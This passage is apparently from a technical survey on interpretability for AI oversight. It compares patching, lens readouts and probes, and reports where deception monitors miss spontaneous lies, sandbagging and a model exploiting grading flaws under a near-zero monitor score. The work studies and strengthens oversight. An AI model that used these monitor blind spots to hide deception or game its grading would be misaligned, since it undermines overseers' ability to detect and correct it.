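The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on what it wrote. Its flip rate fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Someone who checked the small model only on short puzzles would overestimate how much it relies on what it writes in long ones. Both models come from the same family, and looking up invented facts is much simpler than most reasoning a developer would want to monitor.

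### Similar readouts with different effects

Mazaheri tested whether a changed readout, such as the J-lens now showing "ant", is enough to tell that a patch worked without checking the answer. At layer 39, Mazaheri separately patched the residual stream, the attention output, and the output of a single attention head, using the same donors, positions and pairs each time.

All three patches moved the donor's language up the J-lens ranking by similar amounts, but their effects on the answer differed about sevenfold. The ranking shifts were 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 on a logarithmic scale where 1 is a tenfold improvement in rank. The residual-stream patch raised the predicted answer's score relative to the other wrong answers by 2.56, and the other two patches raised it by 0.44 and 0.35. The model switched to the predicted answer in 29 of 80 pairs after the residual-stream patch, in one pair after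 the attention patch, and in none after the single-head patch.

The logarithm makes the readouts look more alike than they were, since the shifts correspond to rank improving by factors of about 68, 48 and 43. But that spread is far too small to explain 29 switches against one. Across pairs, larger shifts went with larger effects on the answer, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.27. A monitor with a threshold on J-lens rank would treat the three cases almost identically.

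The direction that the J-lens reads carries part of the effect. When Mazaheri repeated the residual-stream patch with the donor language's J-lens direction removed, the rate of predicted answers fell by between 19% and 46% in relative terms. Removing the same amount of activation along a random direction made no difference, and neither, on average, did removing the directions for other languages. At least half the effect remained in every case, so the model was also using something that this direction does not capture.

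### Features that the probe reads and features that the model uses

Probes raise the same problem in a different form, because a probe's weights show what the probe relies on, and the model may rely on something else. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

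They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at one layer into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how much a small change in each one would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 with the largest effect on the model's preference.

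Next they deleted groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Deleting features from the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. But deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have wrongly concluded that the probe-only features mattered more to the model's answers.

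The difference between shared and probe-only features shrank in stricter tests. Across five resamples of the data, the shared features changed 10.5% of answers and the probe-only features 5.9%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. They had also chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the output, which biases the comparison in favor of those features.

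Deleting the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model was using at least some of what the probe measured. Deleting a different set of 16 features, chosen for how much each contributed to the probe's score, changed 17.6%. A feature can have a large weight and hardly ever be active, so a probe's largest weights shouldn't be treated as a list of what the model uses.

The deletions did not make the model honest either. In one test with 800 statements, they changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

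### When patching finds no mechanism

Patching sometimes cannot locate the source of a behaviour even when the behaviour is obvious. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without this hint but chose the professor's option with it.

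They patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it and measured how much of the original preference came back. With *m* as the score of the correct option minus the score of the professor's option,

restoration = (*m*(patched) − *m*(hinted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(hinted))

If *m* is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the patch, restoration is 3/6, or 0.5.

In one test, Li and colleagues scanned the last 24 token positions at six layers, using 33 cases in which the hint had changed the answer and 33 matched controls in which it hadn't. Some sites seemed to restore more in the changed cases, but with 144 sites, some will stand out by chance. When they patched the most promising sites together, and when they tried selected sites on cases not used to select them, restoration was higher in the controls. Across all seven tests, they found no site that selectively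 controlled the effect of the hint.

The hint may still have worked through a mechanism that was spread over many sites or that the method was too crude to find. The restoration measure also has problems, because Li and colleagues clipped it to between 0 and 1 and its denominator varied from case to case. They draw no conclusion about whether the written reasoning was faithful, though 73% of the selected transcripts mentioned the professor.

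The behaviour was easy to detect. A GPT-5.4 monitor with access to the question, the reasoning, the answer and the answer key correctly classified all 22 cases it was given. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

Their other experiment, in which the same DeepSeek model reviewed code for security flaws, had the opposite result. Removing a probe's direction from the model's activations changed the verdict in 15 of 59 reviews, while removing random directions changed between 5 and 11. The probe's direction therefore had some causal influence, though less than the 15 changes alone suggest. Yet a jury of three language models graded only 42% of the reviews correctly, even with the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. Giving every review the most common grade would have been correct for 53%.

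Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to state briefly which links each oversight claim depends on, from the model's computation to its written reasoning, its output and the monitor's verdict. For each link, researchers would say whether the evidence supports it, a test failed to support it, or they are assuming it. By this standard, the professor experiment supports using the monitor to flag swayed answers on similar cases, but it does not support showing people the written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

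### Patching in two directions

Researchers can patch the spider pair in either direction. In noising, the procedure described above, they run the web prompt and insert an activation from the anthill run. Denoising is the reverse: they run the anthill prompt and insert an activation from the web run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two measure different quantities, though many studies treat them as interchangeable.

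Imagine that two attention heads both pass on "spider" and that the model needs only one of them. Let the output *Y* be 1 if the model answers 8 and 0 otherwise. Noising one head changes nothing, because the other still works, so its effect is 0. Denoising one head is enough to bring back the 8, so its effect is 1. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. The difference between the two effects is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

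interaction = *Y*(clean) − *Y*(denoised) − *Y*(noised) + *Y*(corrupted)

Here "clean" is the untouched web run and "corrupted" is the untouched anthill run. When either head alone is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. When both heads are necessary, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus the interaction.

When GPT-2 small completes a sentence with one of two names, certain attention heads copy the right name, and backup heads take over if researchers disable the first group. Noising gives the backup heads low scores even though they can copy the name too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found that knocking out all 144 of the model's attention heads reduced its preference for the right name less than knocking out only the 26 heads in the known circuit, which scores for single heads would not have predicted.

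How much this matters depends on the prompts. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for the names task on GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for a task about ordering years on GPT-2 XL. The interaction is small when changing the prompt barely affects the component or the rest of the model, or when the later layers respond almost linearly. For the spider question, this is a good reason to change as few words as possible and to patch in both directions. A null result in only one direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

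### Learned directions that overshoot

Researchers often patch only part of an activation, because a full patch carries over everything that differs between two runs. One popular method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the desired answer. On published benchmarks, swapping along the learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation. Users of the method have taken this as a sign that the direction isolates the concept especially well.

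Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that most of the excess comes from the training. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film review. Swapping the last layer's whole activation at the final position has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt, because the model computes its answer from that activation alone. The learned direction had three times that effect.

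One part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole because the effects of parts at right angles to each other approximately add up. If the whole activation has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. Training has then found the part that most increases the desired answer and left out whatever reduces it, which it can do without finding the concept. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt, instead of rewarding it for increasing the desired answer without limit, its effect was close to that target across 14 models.

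Inside the network, learned directions sometimes had an effect at sites where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. A developer who searched for a "deception direction" this way could find one almost anywhere. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the effect of the whole-activation swap at the same site, because that swap involves no training. J-lens directions avoid this source of inflation because nobody trains them to maximise the effect of a swap, but the comparison would be worth making for them too.

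### Whether a monitor needs causal evidence

None of these tests measures how well a readout detects harmful cases. A probe can rank harmful cases above harmless ones based on information the model never uses, as long as that information reliably accompanies the harm. A monitor's developer could therefore reasonably ask why it matters what the model uses.

The best evidence for not caring whether a model uses what the readout shows comes from very small models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 of them to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property. A model could therefore classify them all correctly by counting or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy. But they classified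 new strings such as ")(" differently, where the numbers match but the order is wrong.

The researchers looked at the models' attention only on ordinary strings. Models with heads whose attention tracked whether the nesting had gone wrong usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But disabling the heads showed that some types of head had been suppressing the rule. The attention pattern predicted the behaviour without causing it, so requiring a causal role would have ruled out a useful predictor.

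That result depends on measuring a correlation across hundreds of models trained in nearly the same way. A developer with one large model can't do this, and has to hope that a correlation found on test cases will also hold in use.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims into three levels and illustrate them with refusals. If a probe on one layer predicts refusals, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations there changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the conditions tested. A third-level claim concerns a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular request that got past its safeguards. Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers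 and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported, though this depends on how one reads words such as "encodes".

Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers should pick practical test tasks and judge methods by how well they perform on them. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is evidence about other settings only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. The early success of the topic-reading probes that Fomin and colleagues examined did not rule out such explanations.

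This is a sound objection to trusting a correlation from one dataset, but a weaker argument for causal tests in particular, because a patch also comes from one set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that changing refusals in an experiment does not show that the same change will work on new kinds of attack. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the effect of disabling a head on familiar strings was only weakly related to its effect on new ones. A developer who wants to know whether a monitor works in a new setting learns more by testing it there than by patching the model in the old setting.

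For screening, measured recall and false alarms on realistic cases should count for more than causal evidence. Causal evidence matters more when no realistic cases exist yet, as with harms that nobody has seen a model cause. It also matters when further training or an attacker might change the model, because either could remove a signal that the model doesn't use without affecting the harmful behaviour. A signal that the behaviour depends on should be harder to remove, although the backup heads in GPT-2 suggest that a model may be able to produce the behaviour another way. With either kind of signal, a low score cannot replace a check on behaviour. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found that a monitor's score could be close to zero while the model persistently exploited flaws in how its work was graded.

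Claims about reasoning are different because they are inherently causal. Suppose the J-lens shows "blackmail" while a model reads a set of emails. An operator who knows how often that word has preceded a real problem can use it to decide which transcripts to open first. But the word alone can't support an incident report's claim that the model threatened an executive because it had been considering blackmail since the third email. Investigators would also need to predict the effect of a patch at that email, run it, and compare the result with controls.

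## The cost of causal tests and cheaper ways to screen

An investigator who already suspects one email can patch the activations there and at a few control positions, but a developer who doesn't know where in the model a reasoning step happens has to run the model again for each place they search.

### Counting the runs

Suppose a model has 60 layers and the prompt containing the spider question has 200 tokens. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes 60 × 200 = 12,000 runs for one pair of prompts, and 12 million for 1,000 pairs. A patch leaves earlier layers unchanged, so an implementation can skip them, but this only halves the work on average. Finer searches need far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations (single numbers inside the MLPs) in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion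 parameters.

A readout needs no extra runs of the model, because it uses activations the model computes anyway. In a model with 8 billion parameters, processing one token takes roughly 8 billion multiplications. If each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe adds 4,096 multiplications.

The J-lens takes more computation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, multiplying by *J* and then by *W* takes about 540 million multiplications at each layer, or 7% of the model's own computation. Reading the whole vocabulary at 15 layers would roughly double the total. An operator who watches for only 50 words can skip the rest of *W*, which reduces the added computation to about 0.2% per layer.

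### One gradient for every site

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once. Let *M* be the score for "6" minus the score for "8", *a* the activation at some site in the web run, and *a′* the matching activation in the anthill run. The exact effect of the patch is *M*(*a′*) − *M*(*a*), and finding it takes a patched run. If *M* were a straight-line function of the activation, its slope at *a* would be enough:

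effect ≈ ∇*M*(*a*) · (*a′* − *a*)

The gradient ∇*M*(*a*) lists how fast *M* changes as each number in the activation changes. Suppose the activation is (1, 2) in the web run and (3, 1) in the anthill run, and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The activation differs by (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

The method needs less compute because a single backward pass, which works from the output back through the layers, gives the gradient at every site. Two forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, give *a* and *a′* for every site, and the rest is multiplication and addition. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. He estimates that patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 30,000 times as much compute.

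Attribution patching uses the derivatives from the prompt under test, rather than averaging them over many prompts as the J-lens does, because the developer wants to know what the activation does on that prompt.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate fails when the slope at *a* is a poor guide to what happens on the way to *a′*.

One cause is saturation. A softmax sets how much attention weight each earlier token gets, and when one token already has nearly all of it, small changes in the scores barely change the weights. With two tokens, the weight on one is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. If that difference is 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003. A patch that lowers the difference to 0 cuts the weight by about 0.5, but extrapolating from the slope gives a cut of only 0.0027, almost 190 times too small.

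The straight-line estimate can also miss a site whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a site raises *M* by 3 directly and lowers it by 2.5 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.5. If the estimate overstates the decrease by 20%, the estimated total is 3 − 3 = 0, and the site drops out of the ranking even though it matters.

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\* to correct these two failures. For attention, it recomputes the softmax exactly after each patch and uses gradients only for later layers. In the example above, it would use the true cut of 0.5. Doing this for all sites together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the −2.5 reveals the direct effect of 3. In a 60-layer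 model, these repeats take about as much compute as 120 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues found them less useful when averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

Curvature elsewhere in the model is harder to fix. If *M* were *a*² and the patch moved *a* from 1 to 3, the slope would predict a change of 4 when the true change is 8. Writing δ for *a′* − *a* and *H* for the table of second derivatives, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into

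error = ½ δᵀ*H*δ + smaller terms

In the example, the first term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which equals the missing amount. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component and is almost unrelated to the curvature of the component itself. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

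Adding the second-derivative term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases, but the term must be computed separately for each component. Zhang and Wang estimate that correcting one head on one prompt takes two backward passes, or about four forward passes. Patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so a developer who doubts an estimate would do better to run the patch.

The estimate's accuracy also depends on the size of the patch. Nanda found it decent for the outputs of single attention heads and bad for the residual stream, where a patch replaces everything the model holds at that position. All 12,000 sites in the example are in the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues are also unsure that the method works for whole layers. When there are too many large sites to patch one by one, they suggest patching them in blocks and then splitting up the blocks with the largest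 effects. With blocks of 20 neighbouring positions, the example needs 600 runs per pair, plus 100 to split the five blocks with the largest effects. That is about 17 times fewer runs than testing every site, though two effects in the same block can cancel and be missed.

### Screening first, patching second

For smaller components, or for residual-stream sites where a trial has shown that the estimates are reliable, the two methods work well together. The developer ranks all 12,000 sites by estimated effect, then runs real patches on the top 20 for each pair. This takes 4 + 20 = 24 passes per pair, or 24,000 for 1,000 pairs, about 500 times fewer than patching every site.

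Patching the 20 shortlisted sites shows which ones the gradient overestimated, but it doesn't test the 11,980 sites that were screened out. If 14 of the 20 turn out to matter, the developer knows that 70% of the shortlist was right, but not how many of the excluded sites also matter.

Testing a random sample of the rejected sites gives an estimate of how many the screen missed. Suppose the developer decides in advance how large an effect has to be to matter, then patches ten randomly chosen rejected sites for each pair. If five of these 10,000 patches have effects that large, the rate is 0.05%, or about six missed sites per pair among the 11,980 rejected. The screen found 14, so its recall is about 70%. Because five is a small count, the true number missed per pair could plausibly be anywhere from two to 14, which puts the recall between 88% and 50%.

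The screen may have missed some sites even if a sample of patches produces no hits. With no hits in 10,000 patches, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the screen misses fewer than about four sites per pair. With no hits in ten patches on a single pair, the upper limit is about 3,100 sites.

| Design | Passes per pair | Passes for 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every site | 12,002 | 12 million |
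| Gradient, then top 20 | 24 | 24,000 |
| Gradient, then top 20 and ten random rejects | 34 | 34,000 |
| Gradient with one extra backward pass per layer, then top 20 | 144 | 144,000 |

Kramár and colleagues check the rejected sites with less compute by patching random subsets of them together. If the output changes no more when a subset includes a particular site than when it doesn't, that site's effect is probably small. Repeating this with many subsets gives an upper limit on the largest effect the screen could have missed, if the effects of separate patches roughly add up.

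The sample can also improve the estimates for unpatched sites. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, attribution patching tends to be wrong in the same direction for many components. They drew a random sample from every part of the ranking, took the median error, and added it to all the remaining estimates. On Gemma-2-9B's MLP neurons, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the highest-ranked neurons.

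Errors also recurred from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang used a set of calibration prompts to learn each attention head's usual error, the error in its estimated average effect on factual questions fell by 75% to 79%. They project that this correction saves more compute than it uses within a few thousand prompts. The single-prompt version is less helpful for finding missed sites because it adds the same number to every estimate, which can change the order only of sites whose estimated effects have opposite signs.

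### Whether cheap scores pick the right sites

Gradient scores have a fairly good record on small components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy reported that a simple method based on these scores beat all existing automated ways of finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several other shortcuts on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that it needed the least compute to locate the most important neurons and attention components. It missed only a small minority of the important ones.

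Attribution patching can still miss important components. In the task where GPT-2 completes a sentence with one of two names, Zhang and Wang found that the method placed 19 of the 20 most important heads in its own top 20. The missing head was the seventh most important, but the method underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. On a task about ordering years, the method found only 70% of the top five heads.

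Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used a more forgiving first screen in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, which looked for the heads in Pythia-410M that respond to the number of times two symbols appear in a prompt. They kept the top 192 of the model's 384 heads, ranked by a score that takes little compute and measures how strongly a head's output favours one answer word over the other. Interventions on single heads cut these to 48, and a search that tested heads together chose up to 12. Disabling the chosen heads removed between 66% and 92% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols, while disabling random sets of the same size from the same layers removed 2% to 7%. The chosen heads clearly matter, but this comparison doesn't show whether the 192 heads rejected at the first stage included others that matter as much.

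Developers might also patch wherever a readout shows the concept most strongly, without computing the gradient. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, tested this with OmniLens, a family of lenses trained, like the tuned lens, to predict the model's final output. They attached lenses to six types of component, including the inputs and outputs of the MLPs, and counted how often toxic words appeared in the readouts. Then they subtracted a "toxicity" direction from each type of component and measured how much less toxic the model's text became.

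In a model with 8 billion parameters, the components where toxicity was most visible were not the best places to intervene. The rank correlation between how visible toxicity was in a component and how much intervening there reduced it was −0.43. Toxicity was least visible in MLP outputs, but changing them reduced it the most. Changing MLP inputs, which scored highly for toxicity, made the text more toxic.

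The negative correlation is weak evidence of an inverse relationship. With only six component types, a correlation at least this far from zero would appear by chance about 40% of the time. The result also depends on a single way of intervening. Still, the correlation should have been strongly positive if the readout were a good guide to where to intervene.

Language models sometimes fail a two-step question because they don't recall the middle step, and adding a representation of that step to the residual stream can help. Pettyjohn and colleagues also used a lens to choose the layer at which to add it. With a deliberately strong intervention, the chosen layer gave 61% of the largest possible improvement on the 8-billion-parameter model and 82% on one with 70 billion, compared with 34% and 66% for the final layer. Only one of the lenses they compared reliably identified a good middle layer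 when they repeated the training. A readout can therefore suggest sites to patch, but a developer should also patch some sites where it shows nothing.

### A probe against a second safety pass

Live monitoring needs a different comparison of resources, because the usual alternative to a probe is to have a model check each request. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured both approaches on two small models that accept images. The requests they used can be safe or unsafe depending on the photograph. For example, a user might ask about serving a dish, and the photograph might show fresh or spoiled food.

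The researchers timed three designs. The first applies a probe to activations saved while the model reads the request. In the second, the model reads the request again with a safety policy added around it, reusing its stored computations for the image. The third repeats the whole run. In the second and third designs, a probe then reads the new activations. Having the model write out a verdict as well would take longer.

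| | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on saved activations | 0.234 ms | 0.226 ms |
| Safety pass, reusing image work | 45.27 ms | 31.84 ms |
| Separate safety pass | 95.82 ms | 223.41 ms |
| Recall on VSCBench, probe / safety pass | 41.3% / 52.9% | 34.9% / 10.1% |
| Recall on MSSBench, probe / safety pass | 29.9% / 55.8% | 40.3% / 26.0% |

On Qwen, the safety pass takes 193 to 409 times as long as the probe and catches 12 to 26 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. On the smaller model, the probe is faster and catches more of them. The recall figures come from photographs not used to train the probes, with thresholds set for 5% false positives. The actual false positive rates on the test data ranged from 2.2% to 6.7%.

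Combining the two did not help much. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues used the safety pass to confirm the probe's alarms, false positives fell to about 1% or less, but recall was lower than with the probe alone. For SmolVLM2 on VSCBench, recall fell from 34.9% to 4.2%.

The small amount of compute needed to run the probe also doesn't include the work of adapting it to new data. The researchers took probes trained on one benchmark, kept the thresholds that should have given 5% false positives, and applied them to the other benchmark. The false-positive rate ranged from 1.7% to 79.5%. Probes moved from VSCBench to MSSBench stayed below 14%, while those moved the other way flagged more than half of the harmless requests.

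Zhang, Qiu and colleagues reset the threshold on harmless examples from the new benchmark, which brought the false positive rate back to about 5%. This result was guaranteed because they checked the threshold on the same examples they used to set it. The probe still ranked unsafe requests little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.67 on the new benchmark and recall averaging only 6% to 14% at a 5% false positive rate. Changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking, so an operator would have to label unsafe examples from the new source and retrain the probe.

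The timings are probably more useful to other developers than the accuracy figures. In both benchmarks, the image alone largely determines whether a request counts as unsafe, and the deployed probe read only activations at the image's positions, which the text of the request cannot affect. Monitoring that had to account for both the scene and the request would be harder but would take about as long to run.

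### Costs paid once, per model and per response

A developer does some of the work only once, mainly writing the prompt pairs, working out their predicted answers and labelling training examples. They can reuse these materials for later models, as long as those models answer the prompts correctly.

For every new model, the developer also has to fit the readout, collect harmless cases to set the threshold, and repeat the causal test. Fitting can be a large job. Full-sized lenses at six points in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model would contain nearly half as many parameters as the model. Pettyjohn and colleagues cut that number by about 98% by restricting each lens to a simpler form, which let them train 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B. Building a J-lens takes many backward passes.

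Computing time per response matters most at scale. For a million requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, handled one at a time, the probe would add about four minutes of computing time and a separate safety pass would add about 27 hours. The two-stage causal test with a random sample takes 34,000 passes per model, or about one extra pass for every 29 responses when spread over a million. Running the test live on each of those million responses would take 24 million passes, even without the random sample.

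Patching would be poorly suited to live monitoring even if it took no time or compute. A researcher can write the anthill version of the spider question in advance, but a user's request comes without a matching variant, and a monitor cannot choose a fact to change or predict the new answer without first identifying what the model is reasoning about. An operator also couldn't use the result alone to decide whether to release a response, because it would show which activations affect the answer, and those can be the same whether the answer is harmful or not.

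## Testing on new kinds of concept and behaviour

An operator who runs a probe on live traffic is trusting it on behaviour that its developers may never have collected examples of. A probe trained on invented facts and exaggerations might not notice a model that misleads a user by leaving something out. A leave-one-type-out test measures this:

1. Sort the examples into kinds, such as fabrication, exaggeration, evasion and omission.
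2. Set one kind aside and train the probe on the others.
3. Choose the layer and the threshold using only the kinds that remain, then freeze both.
4. Run the frozen probe on the kind set aside and on honest answers from the same setting, and record recall and the false-positive rate.
5. Repeat with each kind in turn.

The developer has to freeze the threshold because a new kind of concept or behaviour can shift the scores without changing their order. Suppose honest answers score about 0.1 and familiar lies about 0.9, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.5. If lies of a new kind score about 0.3, AUROC is still 1.0, but the monitor catches none of them.

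### Why a random split is too easy

Researchers often train a probe on a random 80% of a dataset and test it on the other 20%, so the test contains the same kinds of lie as the training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, did this for ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT, and AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. They also tested a general probe, trained only on short factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Its average AUROC on the same ten datasets was 0.689. On the dataset whose prompts pressure the model to lie about facts it knows, the general probe scored 0.374, which means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

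New kinds of lie account for only part of this gap. The general probe was also tested on unfamiliar prompt formats, and on responses the model wrote itself instead of prepared statements.

Splitting the data by topic is a stricter test, but probes can still pass it by using an obvious shortcut. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, history or science) perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. But every lie came from a prompt that first proposed a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the prompt template.

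### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues also built a separate probe for each of 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy. They used a pair of system prompts for each kind. For evasion, one prompt told the model to answer directly, and the other told it to deflect and change the subject. They placed the same factual statements after both prompts and trained the probe to distinguish which prompt the model had received. They then tested every probe on 16 synthetic datasets, one for each kind of deception.

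The matched probe ranked in the top three for its own kind in 8 of the 16 cases. Random ranking would have put it there in about three cases, so training on the right kind helps. But in the other eight cases, at least three other probes did better. The matched probe beat the general one in 12 cases.

Some kinds of deception were easy for almost any probe to detect. The matched probes for evasion, hoaxes and forgery all scored about 0.99, but many other probes scored as high or nearly as high. Natarajan and colleagues accept that their probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, were also strongly correlated (0.84 to 0.97). The counterfeit probe behaved unlike any other, although its prompt is a request for fake sources or evidence and the forgery prompt is a similar request for fabricated details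 or evidence. Two labels that seem synonymous to a person can therefore produce quite different probes.

On the ten more realistic datasets, using the single probe that did best on separate validation data raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset in hindsight raised it to 0.797, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the top probe among many wins partly by luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Even in hindsight, the best probe for sandbagging reached an AUROC of only 0.657.

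One recommendation is for organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and deploy matching probes. This is sensible for a narrow concern, but covering many kinds produces more false alarms. If 16 probes each flagged 1% of harmless responses independently, together they would flag about 15%.

### Lies on request and lies that nobody asked for

Researchers trained the probes above on models they had told to deceive, but operators mostly worry about models that deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer in both directions between these two kinds of deception on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt described a scenario and stated a true fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether it had.

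| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.893 |

The last row may be slightly optimistic, because it reports the token positions that worked best.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces than instructed deception, so a probe that can find the subtle traces also finds the obvious ones. Textual leakage could also explain the asymmetry, because only the probe trained on instructed lies could have learned to detect the instruction.

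The asymmetry was much larger when the probe had to label each response as fabrication, omission or honest. When trained on instructed examples, it correctly labelled every instructed response in the test. On spontaneous responses, it correctly labelled 99.5% of the honest ones but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions, a failure that testing only on instructed responses would have missed. When trained on spontaneous responses instead, it correctly labelled 100% of the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions.

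These results come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote. The judge's labels are also imperfect. On a sample of 120 responses, they matched a human's labels 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% of the time for omission.

### One signal or several

One explanation for partial transfer is that a model has a common representation of deception, which a narrowly trained probe only partly captures. Another is that the model represents different kinds of deception separately.

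Luikham compared the average activation difference between deceptive and honest responses in the two settings and found some overlap. The directions of these differences had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in this model would differ from 0 by only about 0.01.

The steering result doesn't show that the instructed and spontaneous directions represent the same thing. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. But both directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the cosine between them was only 0.05 at the layer Luikham reports. Two nearly unrelated directions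 can evidently both make this model deceive.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share a mechanism. It tested twelve models using identical prompt templates for the two tasks, and found that the tasks shared 40% to 87% of their most important attention heads, depending on the model. It attributes earlier failures of transfer to differences in prompt format.

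*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives evidence for both explanations. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truthfulness data worked well on the other four, but missed sycophantic lies and lies in a setting that inverted what the model was expected to say. A probe trained on the inverted setting scored about 0.28 on the first five kinds, well below chance. But training on all the kinds together worked well on every one.

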